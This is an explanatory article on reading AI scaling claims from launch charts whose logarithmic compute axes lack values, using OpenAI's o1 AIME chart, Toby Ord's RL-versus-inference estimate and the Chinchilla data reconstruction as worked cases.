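# Scaling claims read from AI launch charts with missing axis values

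## Compute charts at AI launches

When an AI company launches a new language model, it often publishes a chart of the model's score on a test against the computing power used to achieve it. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples of computing power. In some prominent cases, the company has left the numbers off that axis. Researchers outside the companies have still read precise claims from the charts and based forecasts of AI progress on them. The best-known example is the chart that OpenAI released in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers.

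### Training a model and running it

Researchers measure compute, the arithmetic that a computer does, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000.

Developers first use compute for training, which begins with pretraining, where the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge volume of human text. Developers of reasoning models such as o1 then add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL). *How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that in this stage the model receives feedback on its solutions to difficult problems. It therefore learns from its own attempts instead of imitating examples. In an experiment described in *How RL Reshapes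 LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave a model 512 problems at each training step, had it write 16 answers to each, scored the answers and adjusted the model accordingly. Over 200 steps, the model wrote about 1.6 million answers. RL compute is the compute used to write the answers and adjust the model. At first it was a small part of the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining.

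Raschka's *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* defines inference compute as the processing power needed to generate a model's outputs in response to a user's query after training. OpenAI and many others call it test-time compute. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic. A reasoning model that generates ten times as many tokens while reasoning therefore uses roughly ten times the inference compute.

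*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) estimates training compute as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of training tokens, and inference compute as 2 × parameters × the number of words written. By these formulas, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about one three-billionth as much, but the company has to use that compute again for every answer. Two charts can therefore show a hundredfold increase as the same distance even though one increase adds a large amount of compute once, during training, and the other adds a much smaller amount to every answer.

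The vertical axis of the o1 chart shows pass@1 accuracy on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with 15 questions per paper. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt. Evaluators usually average it over repeated attempts, so a score can include a fraction of a question. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 averaged 11.1 questions out of 15, or 74%, on the 2024 papers. The post also reports a score of 83% when o1 answered each question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick among 1,000 answers. Those higher scores also come from using more inference compute, but they are not pass@1. For GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this kind of training, the text of the post gives an average of 12%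 on AIME, while the table at the end gives a pass@1 of 9.3%, and the post does not explain the gap.

### The logarithmic horizontal axis

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test with one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 percentage points. The table shows where the results would fall on a chart 10 centimetres wide, first with a logarithmic horizontal axis that starts at one unit, then with a linear one that starts at zero.

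| Compute (units) | Score | Position on a logarithmic axis | Position on an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 10 | 50% | 5 cm | 1 cm |
| 100 | 80% | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the logarithmic axis, the three points form a straight rising line. On the ordinary axis, the same points rise steeply over the first centimetre and slowly over the remaining nine. Going from 20% to 50% takes 9 extra units of compute, going from 50% to 80% takes 90 more, and the whole increase multiplies the compute by 100.

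The span of such a line is the number of orders of magnitude between two points on the horizontal axis, here two. Its slope is the number of percentage points gained per order of magnitude, here 30. The compute ratio is how many times as much compute one point used as the other, and it equals 10 raised to the power of the gain divided by the slope. For a climb from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points, the ratio is 10², or 100. Because the slope is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. At a slope of 20 points, the ratio for the same climb would be 1,000.

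Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed the name "log-x chart" for this format in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025). He argued that it misleads in the opposite direction from the more familiar chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. His example of the latter is a chart of Moore's law, which plots the number of transistors on a chip on a vertical axis running from 1,000 to 50 billion. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, which understates the progress. A logarithmic horizontal axis overstates progress because it makes a flattening curve look straight. The line may suggest healthy progress, but it shows a logarithmic return, in which compute must be multiplied repeatedly to keep the gains constant.

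How much the format makes a trend look better than it is depends on what the reader needs to know. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute at the frontier grew about fourfold a year. While that growth lasts, compute increases tenfold about every 20 months, so equal distances along the axis also represent equal stretches of time, and a straight line means steady progress per year. Ord's warning still applies in full for readers who have to pay for the compute or want to know how long the growth can last.

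A straight line on a log-x chart also has to end, because a score can't exceed 100%. In the example, another tenfold increase would bring the score to 110%. Ord expects the full curve to be S-shaped, flat at the bottom and the top, with a stretch from about 20% to about 80% that looks straight. A slope measured in that stretch therefore doesn't apply to the rest of the curve.

### OpenAI's o1 chart

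OpenAI published its chart on 12 September 2024, near the top of the launch post. Two side-by-side scatter plots show o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, plotted against train-time compute on the left and test-time compute on the right. The dots rise from left to right in both plots. Both horizontal axes are labelled "log scale" but have no numbers, so a reader cannot tell how much compute a dot represents, or how many times more compute it represents than the dot beside it. Ord points to a later OpenAI version of the chart with relative numbers on the axes in the preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

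OpenAI made few claims about the chart in its text. The caption reads "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". In the body, OpenAI wrote that performance consistently improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. It added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them. It also called its training process highly data-efficient, which does not specify how much compute the process used.

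OpenAI did not compare the steepness of the two panels. It gave no slope or formula for either line and did not predict how far the lines would continue. It equated train-time compute with "more reinforcement learning", which suggests that the left axis leaves out pretraining, but it did not specify what it had counted. It also did not say how long the model was allowed to think at each dot in the left panel. A general note just below the chart says that OpenAI evaluated o1 at its maximal test-time setting unless otherwise specified. That may apply to the left panel, but it cannot apply to the right one, where thinking time varies.

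Outsiders began to interpret the chart within a day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, described the test-time panel as a log-linear relationship, in which accuracy rises linearly as compute rises exponentially. Readers can infer this without axis values, from just the words "log scale" and a row of dots close to a straight line.

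The straight line is also a weak finding, because crude methods produce one too. ARC Prize pointed to the programmer Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and checked them against the worked examples. When he varied the number of programs, accuracy again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Ord made the same comparison with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Its curves also looked roughly straight between 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it, but he thought the published data gave little evidence either way. A straight line on a log-x chart therefore doesn't show that the method behind it is efficient. Evidence of efficiency would have to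 come from the slope, or from how much compute the line starts with.

### Why outsiders rely on the charts

Companies seldom release the data that would make this interpretation unnecessary. Ord notes that developers often treat the training curves of their leading models as confidential. Epoch AI found little public information on the compute used for reasoning training, with DeepSeek the main exception among frontier developers. When OpenAI showed a similar training chart for o3, the successor to o1, in a launch video, the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen. OpenAI also disclosed little about inference at first. ARC Prize complained that OpenAI had fixed o1 at one point in the range of possible thinking times and hidden the details from developers, who could not plot the curve themselves.

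Readers cannot work out the missing values from theory either. Researchers have settled on pretraining recipes whose results improve predictably with compute, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes scaling reinforcement learning (RL) as "more art than science". Academic groups publish complete RL curves, but for small models. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of training for models of 12 and 14 billion parameters and used them to predict the rest. The reliability of the predictions varied with the training data and the subject of the test. An outsider cannot assume that a slope from experiments like these applies to a company's largest model.

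The launch chart is often the only published evidence of how a frontier model's performance changes with more compute. Companies still release such charts. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, for example, it included plots of accuracy against RL compute, measured in training steps.

Claims based on these charts differ in how much they depend on the missing axis values. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) fits a mathematical model of reasoning to the two o1 panels, using figures that are not in the chart, including an outside estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1's training compute and a budget of 64,000 tokens per task. According to the paper, its conclusions still hold because they depend on the general shape of the curves and not on precise values. A claim about how many times more compute a given gain requires is less secure, because it depends on the span of an axis without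 numbers and on a slope measured from a handful of dots. A claim about how many dollars or FLOP the next gain will require also depends on knowing the absolute amount of compute at some point on the line and having a reason to think the line continues.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 essay behind his preprint, Ord argued that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute. He derived this figure largely from the two o1 panels. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responded in February 2026 that it was hard to draw strong conclusions with the numbers removed and so few data points, and that the figure deserved "a grain of salt".

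## What each kind of axis lets a reader recover

Epoch AI's objection about the missing numbers is stronger against some claims than others, and a short formula shows which claims need the numbers.

### Position and compute

On a logarithmic axis, the position of a point depends on its compute as follows:

p = a + b·log₁₀(C)

Here p is the distance from the left end of the axis, C is the compute, a is the position of one unit of compute, and b is the length of axis that represents one order of magnitude. In the 10-centimetre chart described earlier, one unit of compute was at 0 cm and ten units were at 5 cm, so a is 0 and b is 5 cm. Changing the unit of compute changes only a. If the unit was 10²⁰ FLOP and a reader counts in single FLOP instead, the dots do not move and b is still 5 cm, but a becomes −100 cm, because a single FLOP would lie a metre to the left of the chart.

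Subtracting the position of one point from that of another removes a altogether:

p₂ − p₁ = b·log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

Anyone can measure the distance between two dots along the compute axis with a ruler. A reader who also knows b, the length of one order of magnitude on that axis, can work out the compute ratio. If b is 5 cm, for example, two dots 3 cm apart differ by 0.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.

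The formula has two unknowns, a and b, so a reader needs two facts to find both. Two labelled values on the axis are enough. A reader can also use one known compute ratio to find b, and then one known amount of compute to find a. The ratio and the amount can come from outside the chart, such as from the text of a launch post or an independent estimate of a model's training compute.

### Numbers, tick marks and bare axes

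An axis with numbers and a unit lets a reader recover both a and b. Relative numbers, such as 1, 10 and 100, give only b. Tick marks without numbers also give only b, and only if the reader can tell which ticks are a factor of ten apart. In both cases the reader can't recover a, because the chart would look the same if every compute value were a thousand times larger.

An axis labeled only "log scale" gives neither a nor b. A reader could replace every compute value C with k·Cᵐ, for any positive k and m, and some choice of a and b would still put the dots in the same places. An increase that one reader takes to be 100-fold could be tenfold (m = 0.5) or 1,000-fold (m = 1.5).

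From a logarithmic compute axis with no values, a reader can still recover the order of the points and the relative lengths of the gaps between them. If the second gap is twice as long as the first, the second compute ratio is the square of the first, so the ratios could be 3 and 9, or 10 and 100. A reader can also check whether the points form a straight line, since stretching an axis evenly does not bend a line.

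If the type of scale is unknown too, a reader can recover only the order of the values. Three evenly spaced dots could represent 1, 2 and 3 units of compute, or 1, 10 and 100. A straight line through them would mean steady returns in the first case and sharply diminishing returns in the second.

A reader may not be able to tell from the wording around a chart which axis is logarithmic. In his essay for Forethought, Ord noted that "linear-log" is the technical name for a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, and that "log-linear" refers to the more familiar kind with a logarithmic vertical axis. Yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) both use "log-linear" for improvement during RL. Both companies probably mean that the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as ARC Prize did when it used the term for o1, but a reader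 should still check the axis.

### What different claims require

A claim is safe only if it stays true for every set of compute values that would produce the same chart. The table applies this test to some common claims.

| Claim | What the reader needs | Least informative axis that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| More compute improves the score | The order of the points | Any axis |
| The score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute | The type of scale and the relative gaps | Bare axis marked "log scale" |
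| Each tenfold increase adds a certain number of points | b | Tick marks or relative numbers |
| One model needs a third of the compute of another for the same score | b, with both models on one axis | Tick marks or relative numbers |
| One panel has a steeper slope than another | The ratio of the two b values | Tick marks or relative numbers on both panels |
| The next gain will cost a certain number of FLOP or dollars | a and b | Numbers with a unit |

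The fifth claim is the easiest to get wrong, because how steep a line looks on the page depends on b as well as on its slope. A line that rises 6 percentage points per centimetre has a slope of 30 points per order of magnitude if b is 5 cm, but only 15 if b is 2.5 cm. Lines in two panels can therefore look equally steep even when one kind of compute yields twice as many percentage points per order of magnitude as the other. A reader can compare the slopes without knowing either b value, as long as they know the ratio between the two.

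Claims about efficiency can need more information than claims about slope. In the Forethought essay, Ord explained that moving a curve to the left on a log-x chart lowers the cost of every score by a constant factor. He thought this useful but not especially impressive when costs grow exponentially, and considered it better to make the curve steeper. His example was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. This halves the exponent in the program's computing costs, which would double the slope.

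Relative numbers are enough to compare slopes on two separate charts, but they can hide that one curve is further left than the other. Suppose two companies each label their first dot "1", and one needs only a tenth of the other's compute at every score. Their charts would be identical. To see the difference, a reader would need the actual compute for the first dot on each chart, or both curves on a single axis.

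The effect of scaling RL on total training compute also depends on a, as a calculation in Ord's paper illustrates. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, or about 9%. If RL compute already equals pretraining compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The two steps have the same length on a log-x chart and could bring the same gain in score. If the axis shows only relative numbers, a reader can't tell which step a company faces.

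### Three conclusions from the o1 picture

Ord's estimate depends on the ratio of two b values. In his reading of the o1 chart, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80% in the inference panel and from about 33% to about 66% in the RL panel. Let D₂ be the span of the inference line in orders of magnitude, and D₁ the span of the RL line. The slopes are then 60/D₂ and 33/D₁ percentage points per order of magnitude. Dividing the first by the second gives the exponent ratio, the number of orders of magnitude of RL compute that match one order of magnitude of inference compute:

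exponent ratio = (60/D₂) ÷ (33/D₁) = 1.82 × D₁/D₂

The accuracies come from the vertical axis, which has numbers, and the spans come from the horizontal axes. The result changes a great deal with the spans.

| RL span (D₁) | Inference span (D₂) | Exponent ratio | Increase in RL compute that matches 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | about 4,300-fold |
| 3 | 2 | 2.73 | about 280,000-fold |
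| 2 | 3 | 1.21 | about 270-fold |

All three rows fit the same arrangement of dots on two axes with no values. The values in the last column differ by a factor of about 1,000 between the second and third rows, although each of those rows changes only one span, and only by one order of magnitude. Ord's figure of 10,000 comes from the first row, with the exponent ratio rounded up to 2.

If both spans were 3 orders of magnitude instead of 2, the exponent ratio would still be 1.82. The conclusion about RL and inference therefore depends on the spans being equal, not on their length. Ord's other conclusion from the chart, that 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, does depend on the length. With a span of 3, the same gain would take 1,000 times more compute. The panels' equal width isn't evidence that the spans are equal, because plotting software usually fits each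 axis to its own data.

In his October 2025 essay, Ord wrote that a reader could see both axes "covering almost exactly two orders of magnitude" even without the numbers. That reading must come from marks in the picture, because the words "log scale" don't specify how much an axis spans. In his later paper, he cites the OpenAI version, which has relative numbers and major tick marks, as confirmation of the spans.

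He also changed his wording between the essay and the paper. The essay said the climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference was "almost certainly" what was happening in the o1 chart, and the paper drops the qualification. The essay said that all numbers had been removed, which the paper narrows to "all absolute numbers". Both changes are justified, because a reader can recover *b* for each panel from the relative numbers, but not *a*.

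The relative numbers also resolve part of Epoch AI's objection, since missing axis values are no longer a good reason to doubt that the spans are equal. Epoch AI also urged caution because there are few data points and scaling trends are sensitive to details that outsiders lack, and those reasons still apply.

### Compute axes in company documents

OpenAI had used relative numbers before o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two charts with a horizontal axis of "training compute normalized so that GPT-4 is 1". OpenAI withheld the absolute figure, citing competition and safety. One chart plots loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a set of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI fitted a curve to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. The curve had this form:

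L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, E is the level it approaches with unlimited compute, and α determines how quickly it gets there. Measuring compute as a fraction of GPT-4's changes A but not α or E, so an outsider can still learn from the chart how loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute. They can also check that the curve correctly predicted GPT-4's loss, although OpenAI had fitted it only to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The chart doesn't show how much compute GPT-4's training used, but a single outside estimate of that amount would convert every value on the axis into FLOP.

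Charts and results that companies have published since then use several different units.

| Chart | Horizontal axis | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME, launch post (September 2024) | Training and test-time compute, "log scale" | From those words alone, order and relative gaps |
| o1 on AIME, later version | The same, with relative numbers | Compute ratios within each panel |
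| o3 on ARC-AGI | Dollars per task, with numbers | Cost ratios and absolute costs |
| GPT-5 and o3, launch charts (August 2025) | Tokens | Token ratios between the models |
| Muse Spark during RL (April 2026) | Training steps | At most, ratios of steps |
| MAI-Thinking-1 during RL (June 2026) | Progress through training, "many thousands of steps" in the text | At most, ratios of steps |

xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 compared amounts of training compute with bars instead of plotting a score against them, so it gives no slope.

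The ARC-AGI chart is the only one in the table with absolute dollar amounts, but they turned out to be unreliable. The chart originally put o3 at about $20 per task on its low setting and $3,000 on its high setting, with scores of about 76% and 88%. In an April 2025 social-media thread, Ord (2025) pointed out that the low-setting estimate had risen to $200 and presumed that the high-setting estimate had risen to $30,000. If so, the error was in a. The two settings still differ in cost by a factor of 150, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, so the slope between them is still about 5.5 points per order of magnitude. However, o3's cost relative to any model whose estimate stayed the same rose tenfold.

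A company can also supply a compute ratio in its text. In February, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) described o3 only as trained with "significantly greater compute resources than o1", which tells a reader only which model used more compute. In its o3 launch post two months later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". A reader who can identify the two points on a chart separated by this tenfold increase can measure the distance between them and obtain b. The passage is about reinforcement learning, so "training compute" probably means RL compute, but OpenAI did not specify.

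A ratio like this does not give a slope by itself. In the February paper, OpenAI reported that o3 improved on o1 by 22.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Combining the two documents does not establish a slope of about 23 points per order of magnitude of training compute. OpenAI had also increased inference compute by an order of magnitude, so the gain cannot be assigned to one kind of compute, and the score came from an early version of o3.

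When two models share an axis, a reader can measure the horizontal distance between their curves. Ord found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same performance, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, so measuring it requires b but not a. The reader also needs to know the axis's unit. OpenAI titled its comparison of o1 and o3 on AIME and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, "Cost vs performance". If that is the graph Ord measured, the factor of three is a ratio of costs, and it equals the ratio of tokens only if the two models cost the same per token.

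Training steps are a less direct measure of compute. If every step used the same amount, step counts would work like relative numbers and give b. But Meta reports that on some tests, including AIME, Muse Spark's reasoning grew longer during RL, then much shorter, then longer again. Writing answers uses part of each step's compute, so the compute per step probably changed too. Suppose a score rises 30 points while the number of steps increases tenfold, and the average step over the whole run uses twice as much compute as the average step in the first tenth. Compute then increases 20-fold, and the slope is 23 points per order of magnitude instead of 30.

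Even an accurate compute ratio can change with the unit. Microsoft AI compares model designs by "efficiency gain", which is how many times as much training its standard design would need to match an alternative's result. One alternative had an average gain of 1.03 when Microsoft AI measured training in FLOP, which made it slightly better than the standard design, but 0.82 when it measured training in time, which made it clearly worse. If an axis were labelled only "compute" and gave relative numbers, a reader could not tell which measure the company had used.

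## Recovering the scale from the picture

To get a compute ratio from a chart without axis numbers, a reader has to find b, the length of one order of magnitude on the horizontal axis. Unnumbered tick marks are often enough, because the ticks on a logarithmic axis follow a fixed pattern. The reader finds the best copy of the chart, identifies the pattern, measures its length and converts the distances between dots into ratios. If the company has also published a numbered version of the chart, the reader can use it to confirm or correct the result.

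### Finding the best copy

A raster image, such as a screenshot, stores a chart as a grid of coloured pixels. A vector image stores it as drawing instructions, with coordinates for every dot, line and tick mark. SVG files normally contain vector images, and PDFs can contain either kind. Zooming in shows which kind a chart is, because the edge of a dot stays sharp in a vector image and breaks up into squares in a raster image.

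Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, measured how much of the original data can be recovered from a vector file. They plotted known data with Matplotlib, a common plotting library that writes the position of each dot into a PDF to ten decimal places. From those positions, they recovered every number exactly as the computer had stored it. They estimate that a person clicking on points in a raster image, using a tool such as WebPlotDigitizer, gets perhaps two or three significant figures, but they report no test of this.

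With a vector file, most of the error comes from calibration, or working out what value each position on the axis represents. Sun and Xiao put this error at 0.01% to 0.1% of the axis range. On an axis that covers two orders of magnitude, 0.1% of the range is 0.002 orders of magnitude, or about 0.5% in compute. Their tests on published figures gave similar results. For a plot of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, the recovered curve matched the official record to about 0.05% of the range. In a larger audit of figures whose authors had deposited the data, the median error was about 0.09%. The error was 0.12% for one figure made with MATLAB and 0.25% for one made with OriginLab.

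Converting a PDF to SVG loses some precision, but about eight significant figures remain, far more than a compute ratio needs.

These error rates are for axes with printed values. Sun and Xiao's program, FigVerify, calibrates an axis from the values beside its ticks and rejects the axis if it can read fewer than two of them, so it would reject the horizontal axes of the o1 launch chart. A vector copy of that chart would still give precise positions for the dots and ticks, but a reader would have to work out the scale from the spacing of the ticks.

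### Identifying the tick marks

Plotting software usually puts major ticks on a logarithmic axis at the powers of ten, and minor ticks at 2 to 9 times each power. A minor tick's position within a tenfold step, as a fraction of the step, is the base-10 logarithm of its digit. The table gives these positions and the pixel distances on an axis with 200 pixels per tenfold step.

| Tick | Fraction of the tenfold step | Distance from the start of the step | Gap from the previous tick |
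|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.301 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 95.4 | 35.2 |
| 4 | 0.602 | 120.4 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 139.8 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 0.778 | 155.6 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.845 | 169.0 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 0.903 | 180.6 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 0.954 | 190.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 200.0 | 9.2 |

The gaps between ticks shrink from 60 pixels to 9 and then jump back to 60. The tick between the 9-pixel gap and the next 60-pixel gap is a power of ten. A reader can't tell which power, so the ticks give compute ratios but not absolute amounts.

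Some charts have minor ticks but no major ones. This can happen when a designer removes the numbers, because some software treats major ticks and their labels as a single set. The widest gap then runs from 9 to 20, and at the same scale it is 69 pixels long instead of the usual 60. A reader who mistook it for the gap from 1 to 2 would calculate 230 pixels per order of magnitude and read a 100-fold increase in compute as about 55-fold.

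To avoid this mistake, the reader can measure from any tick to the matching tick in the next repeat of the pattern. That distance is one order of magnitude, whether from 1 to 10 or from 9 to 90.

The o1 launch chart probably lacks major ticks. Its horizontal axes have unevenly spaced ticks, and Ord describes the later version as having "labels (and major tick marks) included", which implies that the launch version lacked both. The repeating pattern of minor ticks would explain how he could tell, before he cited the later version, that each axis covered about two orders of magnitude.

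On an axis too short for the pattern to repeat, the ratio between neighbouring gaps can identify the ticks. Gaps of 35 and 25 pixels, for example, have a ratio of 1.4, which fits the ticks 2, 3 and 4. The gap from 2 to 3 is 0.176 orders of magnitude, so b is 35 ÷ 0.176, or about 199 pixels. This method works less well towards the end of a tenfold step, where the ratios are closer together. The ratio is 1.13 for the ticks 7, 8 and 9 and 1.12 for 8, 9 and 10, and a raster image is rarely sharp enough to distinguish the two.

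### Converting pixels into ratios

Rearranged, the earlier position formula gives the compute ratio between two dots whose centres are a distance d apart:

C₂/C₁ = 10^(d/b)

Suppose the matching ticks in a screenshot are at pixels 140, 340 and 540. They span 400 pixels and two orders of magnitude, so b is 200. If the outermost dots are at pixels 170 and 530, they are 360 pixels apart, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the last dot represents about 63 times as much compute as the first. Measuring the axis instead of the dots would give 100 times, because plotting software often leaves a margin between the outermost dots and the ends of the axis.

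An error in d multiplies the ratio by 10^(error/b). At 200 pixels per order of magnitude, a 3-pixel error changes the ratio by a factor of 10^0.015, or about 3.5%, so the 63-fold increase could be anywhere from 61-fold to 65-fold. The percentage is the same for small and large ratios, but it depends heavily on image size.

| Pixels per order of magnitude | Effect of a 1-pixel error | Effect of a 3-pixel error | Effect of a 10-pixel error |
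|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7% | 15% | 58% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 7.2% | 26% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 12% |
| 400 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 5.9% |

By contrast, the effect of an error in b grows with the distance. If a reader measures b over a single order of magnitude and gets 203 pixels instead of 200, a true 10-fold increase comes out as 9.7-fold, but a true 10,000-fold increase comes out as about 8,700-fold. Measuring b over the longest available stretch reduces the error. A 3-pixel error over two orders of magnitude changes b by only 1.5 pixels.

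Errors of this size matter little for Ord's comparison of RL with inference. If the measurements were off by 3 pixels in each panel, in opposite directions, the true spans could be 2.015 orders of magnitude for RL and 1.985 for inference. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference would then take about a 4,900-fold increase in RL compute, instead of 4,300-fold.

### Tick marks that mislead

The largest errors come from misreading the ticks, and evenly spaced ticks are the most ambiguous because they may mark either powers of ten or doublings. Researchers who vary the number of attempts at a problem often double it each time, and the 2,048 programs per puzzle in Greenblatt's experiment are eleven doublings of one. Six equal gaps would mean a 64-fold increase if each was a doubling, and a millionfold increase if each was a factor of ten. To tell which scale was used, the reader needs minor ticks,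 a number in the text or another version of the chart.

Some software draws minor ticks only at 2 and 5. At 200 pixels per order of magnitude, the gaps between ticks are then 60, 80 and 60 pixels, and the pattern still repeats every 200 pixels.

A designer who redraws a chart for a web page may also add or move ticks to improve its appearance. The reader can check for this with the table above. If b is 200 pixels, the tick for 5 should be about 140 pixels from the start of its tenfold step, and the tick for 8 about 181. If several ticks are off by more than the measurement error, the reader should not use any of them. Correctly spaced ticks don't prove that the dots are in the right place, since the designer could have moved only the dots.

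A broken axis leaves out part of the scale, and a zigzag or two short slashes usually mark the cut. Distances are still valid within each side of the break, but not across it. A dot for a model with no RL creates a similar problem on a log axis, because zero has no logarithm. The chart's maker had to choose a position for that dot, so its distance from the next one has no meaning.

Video frames are usually the worst copies. Compression blurs the edges of dots and ticks, and the chart may fill only part of the screen. If four orders of magnitude span 400 pixels, each takes up 100, and a 3-pixel error changes the value by about 7%. Stretching the whole picture evenly doesn't affect the result if the reader measures b and d in the same frame. Filming a slide at an angle does, because it makes b longer on the near side than on the far side. Measuring b at both ends of the axis reveals this distortion.

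Ord took his chart of o3's training from OpenAI's launch video. He reads o1's training as covering three orders of magnitude and o3's as covering one more. OpenAI reported an extra order of magnitude of training compute for o3, which supports his reading for o3 but doesn't test his reading for o1.

### The o1 chart with relative numbers

A company may reuse a launch chart in a paper or talk and label it more fully there, so it is worth searching for other versions before relying on pixel measurements. If the launch chart and the numbered version plot the same data, the gaps between the dots should be in the same ratio in both, such as 2:3:4, and the scores should match. If they don't, the company may have changed the data as well as the labels, and the scale of one version may not apply to the other.

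The version of the o1 chart with axis values is the one Ord reproduced in his revised preprint. His citation doesn't clearly identify the source. He credits the chart to "OpenAI (2025)", but the only OpenAI entries for that year in his reference list are 2025a (the April launch post for o3 and o4-mini) and 2025b (the August launch post for GPT-5).

A likely source of the figure Ord reproduced is OpenAI's February 2025 paper on competitive programming, which Ord's list omits. One of its figures is captioned "Additional RL training and additional test-time compute improves competitive mathematics performance". The year, the subject and the two kinds of compute all fit, but neither the caption nor the surrounding text gives axis values or confirms that this is the same figure.

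Anyone who wants to cite the numbers should compare the figure in OpenAI's PDF with Ord's copy. A match would show that OpenAI published the labels, and that they aren't a guess by someone who redrew the chart. If the PDF's figure is a vector image, it would also give the dots' positions more precisely than a screenshot of the launch post.

Readers can check that both axes cover a factor of 100 by measuring the pattern of minor ticks on the launch chart, so this evidence holds despite the doubt about the source. The numbered edition mainly rules out a mistake about what those ticks represent.

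### Rebuilding the Chinchilla data from a figure

The best-documented case of researchers recovering AI scaling data from a picture concerns pretraining. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to learn how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double the number of training tokens, and they trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly.

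Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to reach this conclusion. One of them fitted a formula for the final loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The other terms are the added loss from limited model size and limited data. The two exponents determine how a developer should divide additional compute between model size and data.

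In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat this fit using data from one of the original figures. Each dot in the figure was a trained model, its position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They downloaded the PDF from arXiv, converted it to SVG and extracted each dot's coordinates and fill colour. They used the axis labels and ticks to convert the coordinates into parameters and FLOP. To convert the colours into losses, they went down the colour scale beside the chart pixel by pixel and calculated the loss for each shade.

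They recovered data for 245 models and described two sources of error. The model-size axis had labels but no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label lined up with its value. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They also left five models out of their main fit. These had very little training data for their size, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. Including them made the estimates less certain but did not change the main conclusions.

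| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fit didn't match the recovered data and contradicted the paper's own advice. It implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. The new fit also gave about 20. Individually, only the changes in E and β were statistically significant. The estimate of B was so uncertain that even a fivefold difference was not significant.

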